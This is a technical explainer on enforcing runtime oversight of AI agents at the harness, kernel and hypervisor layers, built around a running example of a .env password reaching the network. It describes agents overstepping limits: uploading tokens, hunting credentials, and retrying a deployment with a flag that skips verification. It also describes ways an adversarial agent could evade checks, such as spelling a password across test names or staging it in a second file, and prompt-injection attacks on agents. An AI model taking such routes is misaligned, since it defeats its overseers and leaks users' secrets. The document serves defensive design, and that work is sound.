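# Where to enforce runtime oversight of AI systems: software, kernel, hypervisor and hardware

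## External checks and the layers they can run on

Runtime oversight of an AI system means checking its actions from outside while it runs, with the means to allow, change or stop each one. It matters most for systems that edit files, run commands and call web services with little human attention. Developers can put the check in the software around the AI model, in the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system), in a hypervisor (software below the operating system that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart), in memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, or on separate hardware that can cut the machine off. An enforcement point is any place where a mechanism can inspect an action and stop it.

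Choosing a layer for a check looks like a trade-off between tamper resistance and information. A check at a lower layer is hard for the AI system to tamper with, but it handles bytes and addresses, which give it little information for telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A check at a higher layer handles commands in nearly plain language, but it runs in the same environment as the software it has to restrain. How far this trade-off holds is the main thing to settle before deciding where to enforce a rule, and it may differ from rule to rule.

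### Agents, harnesses and external checks

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or calling web services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness assembles a list of messages, starting with standing instructions and the user's request, and passes it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

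A developer can try to make such an agent follow a rule by training the model or by writing the rule into the text it reads. Both methods change how likely the model is to request a forbidden action, but neither guarantees that it won't. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rule enforcement for coding agents, describes compliance with written instructions as probabilistic and lists planning errors, injected text and the side effects of scripts among the causes of breaches. Pirch and colleagues similarly note that only the model applies the security guidance in a personal agent's instruction files, so text that arrives later can override it.

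An external check leaves the model as it is and works on the action. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of one such check on the company's coding agent, the engineers imagine a file that tells the agent to post secret keys to some web address. Their check never receives that file. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and a request to send keys to an outside address conflicts with the user's wishes whatever prompted it. The engineers also withhold the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the check into a bad decision. (The check is itself a language model and makes mistakes of its own. "External" describes where a check stands, and promises nothing about its accuracy.)

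Checks on an agent's actions cannot enforce every rule. Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and split them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required, forbade or conditioned something the agent does. About 17% of those rules concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain one's reasoning before making changes. Another 38% depended on what a file contains. A check in the operating system could decide the remaining 607 rules, a little under half, from events such as opening a file or starting a program. A single event was enough for 29% of all the rules, while 16% required a history of several. Language models did the labelling and people reviewed only a sample of 100 statements, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Most of the rules are ordinary development practice and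 have little to do with safety.

### One action on its way down the machine

One of the sample rules in that study is "Data read from .env must not reach the network." Software projects commonly keep passwords and access keys in a .env file. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests and publish the results, and the project has a script for this. The script reads .env to get a database password for the tests, runs them, and posts a report to a web service. The report may list only passes and failures, or it may also contain the password if a failing test printed its settings.

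The action starts as text the model outputs. The harness parses this text into a tool call whose only instruction is to run the script by name. The call need not contain ".env" or the web service's address.

The harness then starts a process, a running program with its own region of memory. The process is in user space, where ordinary programs run without direct control of the hardware, so it can reach the disk or the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. It makes system calls to open .env and read from it. Some seconds later, it makes more to connect to an outside address and send data. System-call filtering acts on these requests, which carry file paths, process numbers and network addresses. If the web service uses an encrypted connection, as most do, the script normally encrypts the report in its own memory first, so the kernel receives only encrypted data.

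When the agent runs inside a virtual machine, the kernel is a guest kernel, and the network card it sends data to is a virtual device that the hypervisor or a helper program emulates in software. From there the data passes through the host's network software to the physical network card, as packets with addresses, lengths and send times. Nothing in a packet links it to the file that the script opened earlier.

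### Privilege levels

The processor enforces the order of these layers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described how the machines of the time did this, and the basic arrangement is still in use. The processor confines a user program to its own memory. Code running in a second, supervisory state can address all of memory, operate the disks and other devices, and set the bounds that confine user programs. The operating system runs in that state, so it can read a program's memory, refuse its requests or end it, while the program has no instruction that does the same to the operating system.

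Virtualization adds another level beneath the kernel. In the design that Intel (2023) documents for its processors, a guest kernel still runs at level 0, the most privileged level and the one it was written for, but the processor restricts what the kernel can do there. Certain instructions and events transfer control to the hypervisor instead of having their ordinary effect, and the hypervisor determines what happens next. The hypervisor keeps full control of the processor and the other hardware. The processor has no bit that guest software could read to find out whether it is running in this restricted mode.

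So code at one level can normally control the levels above it and not those below. "Normally" covers three kinds of exception.

- Every layer accepts requests from above, and a flaw in how it handles them can let the caller take it over. Anderson's account of break-ins in 1972 runs exactly this way. The attacker looks for a mistake that yields supervisory control and then uses, or replaces, parts of the operating system.
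- Administrators can grant power upwards. Zheng and colleagues, whose check runs in the Linux kernel, exclude from their guarantees the case in which an attacker gains the permission to load programs into that kernel.
- Trusted execution environments break the order on purpose. They are regions of memory that even the kernel and hypervisor cannot read, and attestation, a signed statement about the code inside, lets a distant party verify what they hold.

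Many agents have no such boundary between the check and the software it checks. Pirch and colleagues examined open-source personal agents similar to OpenClaw, a popular program that runs on the user's own computer and takes third-party extensions. In many of these agents, the control loop, tools, stored memory and file access all operate in one application-level trust domain. The researchers then attacked four such agents, allowing three attempts at each attack. An attack that tried to overwrite the agent's own source code worked against OpenClaw but failed against the other three, so developers can avoid this weakness through how they build and confine the agent.

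### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The standard for judging an enforcement point comes from the first volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and program it freely. Keeping outsiders away from the computer did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account from writing programs to attack the system from within. A coding agent is in much the same position, and Pirch and colleagues explicitly put the model in the place of the untrusted user.

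Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. He set three conditions for it.

The check must always be invoked. Any programs that escape it become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard as the check.

It must be tamper-proof, for the plain reason that an attacker who can alter the check can switch off everything that rests on it.

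The check must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. This condition gets less attention than the others, but Anderson considered it equally important, because without it nobody has grounds to believe that the check works in all cases. Having a team of friendly attackers test the system is no substitute. Every such team known when Anderson wrote had found flaws, but he argued that if a team found none, the state of the system's security would still be unknown.

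He showed how an existing system fell short on all three counts. The hardware of Honeywell's HIS 635 confined each user program to its own memory, but the operating system, GCOS III, suspended that check while it worked on a user's behalf, so the check did not always apply. GCOS III was also far too big to serve as the reference monitor itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Several successful penetration exercises had already shown that the system was open to tampering.

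A check's trusted computing base is everything, including hardware, that must work correctly for the check to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the check depends on it. The base is easy to undercount. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, count as trusted only its enforcement engine of roughly 1,800 lines and the rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. But the engine runs inside the Linux kernel, and their threat model excludes a compromise of the kernel. Under the definition above, the kernel is also part of the base, as are the processor and any hypervisor underneath. Anderson's own concept also assumed working hardware and physical protection of the machine, and left both to other measures.

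Each layer can normally control those above it, so a check depends on every layer beneath it. Placing the check lower reduces the number of layers it depends on, but this is a good reason to do so only if the low component stays simple. Pirch and colleagues observe that moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only when the parts that receive them have less privilege and something mediates their interactions with the core. Otherwise the designer has only moved the complexity elsewhere.

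### The semantic gap

The argument against placing checks in low layers is the semantic gap between what a layer observes and what an action means. Zheng and colleagues use the term for the gap between a rule in loose natural language and the concrete system actions that enforcement must work on. A programmer understands "Run the full test suite before committing," but a check in the kernel needs the exact test command and a way to tell whether it ran successfully after the last edit.

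Only 26% of the rules whose violations could be seen in system activity were complete as written. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which directory "upstream source" refers to, and 9% required knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had given approval. Checking the .env rule requires project knowledge and also a record of earlier events, because neither reading the file nor opening a connection breaks the rule by itself.

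Lower layers can also show facts that higher layers miss. In the running example, the tool call is the most readable record of the action, but the secret file and the network first appear in the system calls. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent runs a script that it wrote earlier and that contains a commit. A check on tool calls receives only the script's name, so it misses the commit. The upper layers have a better record of what the agent asked for and what the user wanted, while the kernel has a better record of what happened to files and connections.

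### Five questions and three cases

Anderson's conditions and the semantic gap lead to five questions by which one layer can stand comparison with another.

1. Which actions pass through the check, and which can take effect by another route?
2. What can the check establish about an action from the data it receives there?
3. What could disable the check, whether the agent, an outside attacker or a careless administrator?
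4. What has to work correctly for the check to hold?
5. What does the check cost, and what happens when it fails?

Checks add delay, special hardware costs money, and permission requests interrupt users. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of the permission requests it shows them, and that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention. A check can also fail, either by returning a wrong result or by not responding. Someone must decide in advance whether the agent continues unchecked or halts when a check doesn't respond.

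How robust a check must be depends on why the agent might act dangerously. Anthropic's engineers list four reasons: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions that someone planted in text the agent reads, and a model with a goal of its own. For choosing a layer, the first two can count as one case, an agent that errs, because in neither does the agent try to defeat the check.

Anthropic's incident log has several examples of erring agents. One uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Another searched configuration files for other credentials after a login error. A check against this kind of behaviour mainly has to cover the ordinary routes, and Anderson found that the controls of 1972 did just that, being there "to contain accidents or errors". However, eager agents retry when something fails. After a deployment command failed a preliminary test, one of Anthropic's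 agents ran it again with a flag that skips verification. In the running example, an erring agent posts the report without noticing that a failing test has printed the password in it.

Text that an agent reads can mislead it into carrying out an attacker's plan, and the attacker may have prepared carefully. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who has the agent's source code and default settings, including tool names and log locations, but no direct access to the machine. This attacker can use any route the check leaves open, within what the agent is able to do. They judge that models resistant to such manipulation are not a realistic prospect for the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as completely untrusted. In the running example, the attacker only needs to put a comment in a downloaded package, asking the agent to include the "diagnostic settings" from .env in every test report.

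The hardest case is an agent that works against the check. It can examine the machine from inside, write programs, observe what the check blocks and try something else, so all three of Anderson's conditions apply. Before the containment failures at AI laboratories in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that they were not seeing models with goals of their own in practice. In Zheng and colleagues' system, rules set before the agent starts have to hold even if an adversary controls the agent, while rules the agent writes for itself as it runs are meant only to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

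In the running example, an agent of this kind might rewrite the script to hide the password in the test names, letter by letter. Or it might copy the password into a second file, which a different program would send an hour later. In either case, searching the report for the password would find nothing.

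## Checks in the software around the model

An agent can get a password past a search of the report by spelling it out letter by letter in its test names, but it still has to issue a tool call to act on the machine. The harness receives that call along with the conversation that led to it, so a check in the harness is the first that can stop the action.

### From a request to a decision

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the programs that offer tools. As Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes it, the agent's software fetches a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, and a tool server runs the request. The protocol has no built-in step for deciding whether this agent may use this tool with these arguments. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit,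 a public preview from April 2026, adds such a step. It works like this:

1. Before the model reads a tool description, the toolkit scans it for hidden instructions and for names that imitate a trusted tool.
2. The model requests a call, and the software parses the request into a tool name and arguments.
3. A policy engine compares the call with written rules and returns one of three answers: allow, deny or require approval.
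4. An allowed call runs and a denied call does not. A call that requires approval waits for a person.
5. The toolkit inspects the tool's response for planted instructions and leaked data before the agent receives it. A log records the attempt, the decision and the outcome.

A post on a Microsoft blog, by mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, shows what a rule looks like in code:

```python
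Policy.require_approval(
    actions=["delete_*", "write_production_*"],
    min_approvals=2,
    approval_timeout_minutes=30,
)
```

The asterisk stands for any ending, so a request to run `delete_user_record` on user 12345 matches, and two people have to approve it within thirty minutes. The rule works only if each tool's name describes what it does. A general database tool named `run_query` could delete the same record without matching either pattern.

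Evaluating rules like this one takes very little time. Microsoft's own figure, from its launch announcement, is under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions (Microsoft, 2026), which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to reply.

Microsoft also tested how an agent behaves with written safety instructions but no check. It ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reports that the agent violated policy in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios. This is good evidence against relying on instructions alone, but it does not show how many of the violations the toolkit would have stopped.

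### Information that only this layer has

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for a security layer around agents, lists harmful actions that look normal at the level of system calls. An instruction planted in a tool's response is well-formed data. A file write whose content came from a poisoned entry in the agent's memory is an ordinary write. When an agent delegates work to a second agent and gives it too many rights, the operating system handles an ordinary message between two processes. Software in the harness can keep the records needed to distinguish these cases from legitimate ones, because it assembles the conversation, stores the memory and starts the second agent.

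Delegation shows the advantage well. In AgentKernel's design, an agent's effective permissions are the overlap of everything that anyone has granted:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

S_dev is what the developer declared when building the agent, S_ops is what the operator allows in this deployment, and S_ctx is what the current context permits. The agent can do only what all three allow. If the developer allows file reading and web access, and the operator allows file reading and running tests, the agent can at most read files. A sub-agent can receive no more permissions than its parent has, so a careless grant further down the chain cannot widen them. A kernel check would need the same records from the software above it to apply this rule, because the kernel cannot distinguish between two agents that run under the same user account.

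The .env rule is harder to enforce because it concerns a sequence of actions. The agent might open .env with its file-reading tool and later post a message with its web tool, and a policy may allow both calls. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not connect individually allowed actions that together form a harmful workflow.

To enforce the rule here, the software has to label data and keep the labels attached as the data moves. Zou and colleagues describe two ways to do this for an agent's memory. In both, labels record how trustworthy and how confidential each item is. The simple way gives every item in a session the strictest labels found in that session. If a session contains a harmless user preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page, all three are labeled both secret and untrusted, and most of the memory becomes unusable. The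 alternative labels each item according to the sources that support it. This keeps more of the memory usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources, which may lead the software to assign a label that is too lenient.

In the running example, a session-wide label would block every network request after the agent had read .env, including the one that sends the report the user asked for. Labels on individual items would let a clean report through, provided the software could tell which parts of it derived from .env. The software might be able to do this for text that passes through the model's context, but the project's script reads .env itself, so the password may never enter the context.

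### Once a tool has started

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that an application can inspect a tool call and its arguments before execution. Once a subprocess (a program started by another program) has taken over, the application cannot see or control it. Attackers use this to reach a restricted tool through an approved one. The same gap hid the commit in the case Zheng and colleagues describe.

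Anthropic's Claude Code uses separate mechanisms to restrict the agent's file-reading tool and the programs the agent starts. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a deny rule such as `Read(~/.ssh/**)` stops the file-reading tool from opening anything in the folder that holds a user's login keys. Programs started through the agent's command-line tool run in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which paths they can reach. The sandbox does not cover the file-reading tool, and the deny rule alone would not confine a program.

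So an administrator who only writes `Read(.env)` has blocked only one of two routes. The script in the running example can still open the file unless the sandbox blocks that too, and then the tests fail because they need the database password. Inspecting the tool's response would not help much either, because the script sends its report straight to the web service, and the agent may get back only a message that 42 tests passed.

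A harness that reads a script before running it can still miss code that the script downloads later. Pirch and colleagues tried an extension that downloads a program and immediately runs it. This worked against three of their four agents, and they could not meaningfully test the fourth. The name in a tool call also may not match the program that runs. If an extension changes the list of folders where the system looks for programs, or overwrites a helper script, the agent requests a trusted tool and gets the attacker's replacement.

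NVIDIA lists access tokens in .env files among what attackers want to extract, and responds with controls beneath the application, chiefly a block on network connections to unapproved addresses. This would stop a planted instruction from sending the password to an attacker's server, but it would not stop a report to the user's own web service, which has to be on the approved list.

### Rules, model judges and human approval

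A fixed rule always returns the same answer for the same call, and an administrator can read the rule to see why. But it only covers cases that somebody foresaw. mosiddi warns that no built-in rule set is exhaustive and that users must adapt the toolkit's sample rules before relying on them.

A language model can assess requests that no rule covers. Microsoft's toolkit pairs its pattern matching with a classifier meant to recognise dangerous aims, such as destroying data, sending it out or gaining privileges, however the request is phrased. Depending on the policy, the engine blocks the action, refers it to a person or lowers the agent's trust score. AgentKernel applies fixed rules first and consults a model only when those rules escalate a doubtful or high-impact call. This order is sensible because a manipulated model cannot release a call that a rule has already denied. Zou and colleagues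 acknowledge that an attacker who learns how such a classifier decides can write text that it will misclassify, and that nobody has yet established how well their own model-based parts resist attack.

A person approving an AI system's actions can in principle use knowledge that no software has, and NVIDIA describes manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk of planted instructions. But NVIDIA also notes that developers have to keep returning to the application to approve actions, and may get into the habit of approving without review. Anthropic's reported 93% acceptance rate is consistent with this, although the rate would also be high if nearly all requests were harmless. Pirch and colleagues add that malicious extensions can exploit tired users who grant too much.

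NVIDIA recommends asking users for approval less often and making some refusals final. An organisation first blocks access to critical files outside the project, and users cannot override the block, even by approving a request. The agent may then read and write freely inside its working folder, except for configuration files. An allowlist permits specific operations that a task is known to need. Everything else is blocked by default and needs approval case by case. NVIDIA wants a fresh approval each time an action would break the isolation, such as opening a new network connection, and rejects letting one approval cover repeated runs.

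These checks do little to catch the danger in the running example. The user has asked the agent to publish the test results, and the tool call is a request to run the project's publishing script. A rule that permits the script allows the call, and a model judge finds that the call matches what the user asked for. A person who reads the approval prompt sees the same short line of text. To notice the danger, they would have to open the script and guess which tests might fail.

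### Three places for the check

Developers can put the same policy engine inside the agent's process, in a separate process next to it, or in a gateway that tool traffic must pass through. Where they put it has little effect on what it can check about a call, but greatly affects how easily someone can bypass it.

The core of Microsoft's toolkit is a library that runs inside the agent's process. Zou and colleagues object that any code with access to that process can change the policy in memory, skip the check or call the tools directly. They are promoting a rival design, but the toolkit is described in its own documentation, which they quote, as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The danger comes from tools that run code inside the process and commands that edit the check's files on disk, since a model cannot bypass the check by producing text alone. For this reason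 NVIDIA wants agents blocked from changing their own configuration files, even with the user's approval, and wants users to make any changes by hand.

Running the check in a separate process stops the agent's code from writing to the check's memory. mosiddi describes a "sidecar" arrangement, in which the policy engine runs in a second container beside the agent and the two communicate over a local connection. However, something must still enforce the policy engine's denials. If the harness requests a decision from the sidecar and then runs the tool itself, a compromised harness can skip the request and run the tool anyway.

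A gateway forwards the calls itself, so a denied call never reaches the tool. This is the strongest of the three arrangements, provided the tools can't be reached any other way. Zou and colleagues state that, in their own system, the agent must not keep passwords, direct connections or file access that bypass it, and they leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure this. This condition is getting harder to meet. Pirch and colleagues observe that earlier research could assume that agents worked almost entirely through MCP, while current agents increasingly connect to tools directly. The script in the running example starts in the harness's built-in shell, and a gateway for MCP traffic never receives commands run there.

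The table sets the three placements against Anderson's conditions, for tool calls only. No placement covers what a tool does after it starts.

| Placement | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Only for calls that pass through its hooks | Not if the agent can run code in the process or edit its files | No: the whole process is part of the trusted computing base |
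| Separate process | Only if the harness asks and obeys | Yes against code in the agent's process, as long as the operating system keeps the two apart | Feasible for a plain rule engine |
| Gateway | Yes, for tools with no other entrance | As for a separate process, and better on another machine | Feasible for a plain rule engine |

Any check in the table fails the requirement in the last column once a model-based judge is added, because nobody can analyse a language model completely. AgentKernel has this problem too, since its trusted computing base includes its language-model classifiers, along with a remote registry, a local service, three adapters and part of the Linux kernel. The designers concede that they have not minimised this base and have put off formal proofs of AgentKernel's guarantees.

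Developers often mix these arrangements without much planning. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a proposal for a common format, describes agent security as scattered across system prompts, framework callbacks, application code, classifiers and policy engines.

### How far agents resemble operating systems

Pirch and colleagues compare such agents with an operating system to find what the agents lack. In this comparison, the model is the untrusted user, the harness is the kernel, tools are system calls, extensions are programs, and the model's context is memory.

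On a Unix-like system, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one system call, so one check covers nearly all of them. An agent, however, can read the same file with a dedicated tool or any of several command-line programs, and an extension may add another way. Operating systems also keep the memory of different programs apart, whereas in all four agents that the researchers studied, the results of different tools go into one shared context, where one tool's output can influence the next call. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must never run as code, but language models have no widely adopted equivalent because they cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

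The researchers then tested the agents' protections with 16 attacks. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a restricted container. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite, and seven against Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, though four of the 16 did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines, so a small codebase does not by itself prevent such attacks. In all four agents, one user could extract data from another user's session, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to outsiders.

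Some failures came from simple mistakes in the checks. OpenClaw's security audit searches extensions for `eval`, a command that runs text as code, but finds it only if the parentheses are on the same line. Attackers could also alter the logs of three agents, and a log is often the only way to discover that a check has failed. The researchers mostly used default settings and counted an attack as successful if one attempt in three worked. Their results therefore show which attacks are possible, but provide little evidence of how often they would succeed against a carefully configured agent.

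### Products named after kernels and hypervisors

Several products in this layer are named after lower layers. Microsoft suggests thinking of its policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents", and the same toolkit includes a component called Agent Hypervisor. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* describes a Python package that a developer installs with one command and imports into a program. It sorts agents into four "rings" according to a trust score between 0 and 1. An agent starts in Ring 3, where it can only read. Ring 2 allows reversible actions and requires a score above 0.60. Ring 1 allows irreversible actions and requires a score above 0.95 and consensus. mosiddi gives different thresholds, on a scale up to 1,000, and adds that organisations can redefine the rings.

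The processor enforces its privilege levels, also called rings, in hardware, but Agent Hypervisor implements its rings in Python code that compares a score with a threshold. Agents in the package's Ring 0 and Ring 3 all run in the processor's ring 3, along with the package itself and every other ordinary program. Code that could alter the package's memory could also alter the scores.

The package also has a kill switch, which ends an agent's session and hands its unfinished steps to substitute agents. This is useful when an agent makes a mistake, but it works only if the package is still running and the agent hasn't started anything outside the package's control. In Microsoft's own benchmark, a full cycle from creating a session to closing its audit log took 268 microseconds.

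One part of AgentKernel does operate in the real kernel. Before each tool call, a privileged service determines which files and network addresses the tool may use. It loads this list into the Linux kernel through eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs there, and every process the tool starts inherits the restrictions. The components that check identities, filter inputs and label memory sit above the operating system. Zou and colleagues maintain that nobody can bypass AgentKernel, whether a developer embeds it as a library, runs it as a sidecar or uses it as a gateway. This is hard to reconcile with their objection to Microsoft's library, since an embedded copy of AgentKernel would also share the agent's process. They say they have yet to measure speed and security thoroughly, so the case for the design currently rests on arguments.

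In the running example, the publishing script needs both .env and the address of the web service, so its list would have to contain both. The report would therefore go through whether or not it contained the password.

The same paper examines four other agent runtimes, several of which use operating-system terms. AIOS's "kernel" is a web server, and agents that run inside the server's process can bypass its interface. SmythOS is a library that runs in the host application's process. OpenFang enforces its checks on agents it hosts, but not on outside agents that connect to it. Letta is a standalone server that runs tools without isolation by default. These are a competitor's assessments, based on public documentation and code as of May 2026, but it is easy to confirm from how each product installs that all four are ordinary user-space programs.

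### Stopping an agent through the text it reads

A website operator cannot control a visiting agent's harness and can only change what the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often text on a web page can halt an agent during a harmful task.

The agents in the benchmark carry out 550 harmful requests on test websites, ranging from harassment to the collection of personal data. Each request uses one of ten known ways of phrasing things so that a model does not refuse. The stopping text is always on the second page that the agent opens. Some agents refuse before they get that far, so the researchers correct for it:

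KSR_cond = KSR / (1 − ISR)

KSR is the share of all runs in which the agent halts as soon as it encounters the text, before taking any harmful action. ISR is the share in which it refuses without reaching the text. If an agent refuses in 40 of 100 runs without reaching the text and halts at the text in 30 others, the corrected rate is 30 out of the remaining 60, or 50%.

The benchmark compares four kinds of text. AutoGuard, which the researchers developed, is a hidden passage that one language model drafts and refines against test agents. A search procedure then selects the version that works on the widest range of agents. AutoGuard halted 47.1% of runs on average, and a handwritten command to stop halted 46.3%. A notice citing computer-misuse laws halted 22.6%, and a character string optimised by an algorithm against a small open model halted 3.7%. The best single result was 98.11%, for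 AutoGuard against an agent that used Grok-4.3 and also processed images. Rates varied widely between models, averaging 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4 across all four texts.

These rates depend on how readily the agent obeys stop signals. When the researchers gave agents standing instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages, AutoGuard's average fell from 56.8% to 16.4%, and the handwritten command's fell from 62.9% to 7.7%. Anyone who deliberately sends out a harmful agent can easily add such an instruction.

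The text also stops agents doing legitimate tasks. Agents using GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of 250 such tasks on unmodified pages. AutoGuard reduced this to 22%, and the handwritten command reduced it to 0.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that an operator could limit this problem by placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings or bulk exports.

The halt rates are probably more favourable than they would be in real use, because every agent that reached the second page received the text, whereas a real agent might skip it or cut it off. The researchers ran each combination only once. They measured whether the agent halted, but did not check whether the harm would otherwise have occurred.

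Text on a page fails Anderson's conditions because it cannot block an action. It relies on the same weakness that lets a planted comment in a downloaded package redirect a coding agent. Lee and colleagues point out that this kind of kill switch would have to work despite developers' defences against planted instructions, so better defences could make it less effective.

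## Checks in the operating system kernel

A check in the kernel still applies after the harness has started the publishing script. The script and anything it starts, including code it has downloaded, must go through the kernel to open .env or contact the web service. The check therefore covers routes that tool-call guardrails miss, but its rules have to be written in terms of files, programs and connections.

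Linux offers several places for such a check. They differ in how much information about a request is available to the check, and at some of them it can only record the request, not block it.

### One request to open a file

To open .env, the script makes a system call named `openat` and passes the kernel four numbers. The first identifies a starting folder, the second is the memory address where the script has stored the text ".env", the third holds flags such as "read only", and the fourth sets permissions in case the call creates a file.

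Seccomp filters system calls before the kernel starts work on them. A filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, so it can refuse all `openat` calls or only those whose flags request write access. It cannot single out `.env`, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name and cannot read the name itself. It also has no record of earlier calls. Most seccomp filters in production are fixed lists of allowed calls, according to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026).

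Developers can also attach their own code at the entrance to a system call through eBPF, the mechanism that AgentKernel uses to restrict tools. A privileged user loads a small program into the kernel, where a component called the verifier first checks that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. An eBPF program at this point can read the file's name, but the name is still in the script's own memory, so the script can replace it after the check and before the kernel reads it. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, counted 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 and found that 69% take at least one address in the calling program's memory, as do 73% of the calls that appear in the attack signatures of Falco, a widely used monitoring tool. An eBPF program on a tracepoint, the usual attachment point here, can also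 only report the call or end the process afterwards, and cannot refuse the call.

The kernel then copies the name into its own memory, follows any links, finds the file and checks the ordinary file permissions. Just before it opens the file, it calls a Linux Security Module (LSM) hook, a fixed point in the kernel's code where security modules can refuse an operation. The hook receives the file the kernel is about to open, so a program can no longer evade the check by changing the name. Several modules can use the same hook, and a refusal from any of them ends the request. Older modules such as SELinux and AppArmor enforce an administrator's rules about which programs may use which files. Since Linux 5.7, eBPF programs can also attach to these hooks and refuse operations before they take effect.

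Landlock is another security module, but its restrictions come from the process itself. Any program can give up access to files or the network without administrator rights. It can add more restrictions later but cannot remove any, and every program it starts inherits them. A harness can use this to run each command with access only to the project folder, and that limit holds even if an attacker later takes control of the command.

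| Mechanism | Information about the file | Can refuse the request | Can take earlier events into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | Address of the name, and flags | Yes | No |
| eBPF on a tracepoint at the call's entrance | A name that the script can still change | No | Yes |
| SELinux, AppArmor | The file itself | Yes | No |
| Landlock | The file itself | Yes | No |
| eBPF at an LSM hook | The file itself | Yes | Yes |

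Fixed restrictions do not fit the .env rule well. If Landlock stops the publishing script from reading .env, the tests fail, and if it blocks network access, the report cannot be published. A developer could split the script into a test program that can read .env but has no outside connections, and a publisher that has connections but cannot read .env. However, the test program could still write the password into the report, and the publisher could then send it out, without either program exceeding its permissions. To enforce the rule, the kernel must record where the data has been.

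### Labels that follow data

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built after studying projects' instruction files, keeps such a record. Rules that depend on a history of events were a minority in their study, but 81% of the projects had at least one. These rules are also the least complete. Only about 5% of them needed no further context, compared with 26% of all the rules whose violations show up in system activity. An administrator who writes a fixed list in advance can therefore cover very few of them. ActPlane has an AI agent fill in the missing details, since an agent working on the project has usually read the relevant files already. The kernel then enforces the finished rule.

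An ActPlane rule names a source of information, an operation and an effect. It may also include a condition on earlier events and a reason that the agent receives when the rule applies. The three effects are `notify`, which allows the operation and sends the agent a message; `block`, which refuses the operation at an LSM hook before it happens; and `kill`, which ends the process after the operation has happened. ActPlane expresses "run tests before committing" with a condition that the test command has succeeded since the last change to a source file.

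To follow data, ActPlane gives every process, file and network endpoint a set of labels. When information may have moved from x to y, the engine updates the labels of y:

L(y) ← L(y) ∪ L(x)

A process that reads a file receives the file's labels, a file receives the labels of any process that writes to it, and a new process receives those of its parent. The engine stores each set of labels as 64 bits, so the update takes one machine operation. It normally adds labels without removing any. A label therefore means only that information from the source may have arrived.

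### The .env rule in ActPlane

Zheng and colleagues print no finished rule for this policy, but their published grammar permits one like this:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-env-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  unless target "127.0.0.1*"
  because "This process has handled data from .env."
```

A computer uses the address 127.0.0.1 for itself, so the exception lets the tests reach a database on the same machine. When the script reads .env, its process receives the SECRET label. The script then starts the test program, which inherits the label, connects to the local database and writes the report. The report file also receives the label. When the script tries to connect to the web service, the kernel refuses, and the agent receives the reason.

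The refusal does not depend on what the report says, so an agent gains nothing by spelling out the password in the test names, although this would hide it from a search of the report's text. Copying the password into a second file for another program to send an hour later also fails, because both the file and the program that reads it receive the label.

For the same reason, ActPlane also blocks the report the user asked for, which contains only passes and failures. The grammar's `declassify` statement can avoid this by letting a named program remove a label. A project could pass the report through a redaction program and have a separate process publish the result. The rule would then depend on the redaction program, which again has to find the password in the text. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate all 607 rules that the kernel could enforce, and none of the translations used `declassify`.

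The rule could also stop the agent itself. If the agent opens .env with a file-reading tool that runs inside the harness, the harness process acquires the label and can no longer make new connections to a model hosted elsewhere.

The rule applies when a process opens a connection, so a process that connected before reading .env could go on sending data afterwards. The grammar has no operation for sending data over an open connection. A second rule could close most of this gap by preventing any process that has already been in contact with an outside address from opening .env.

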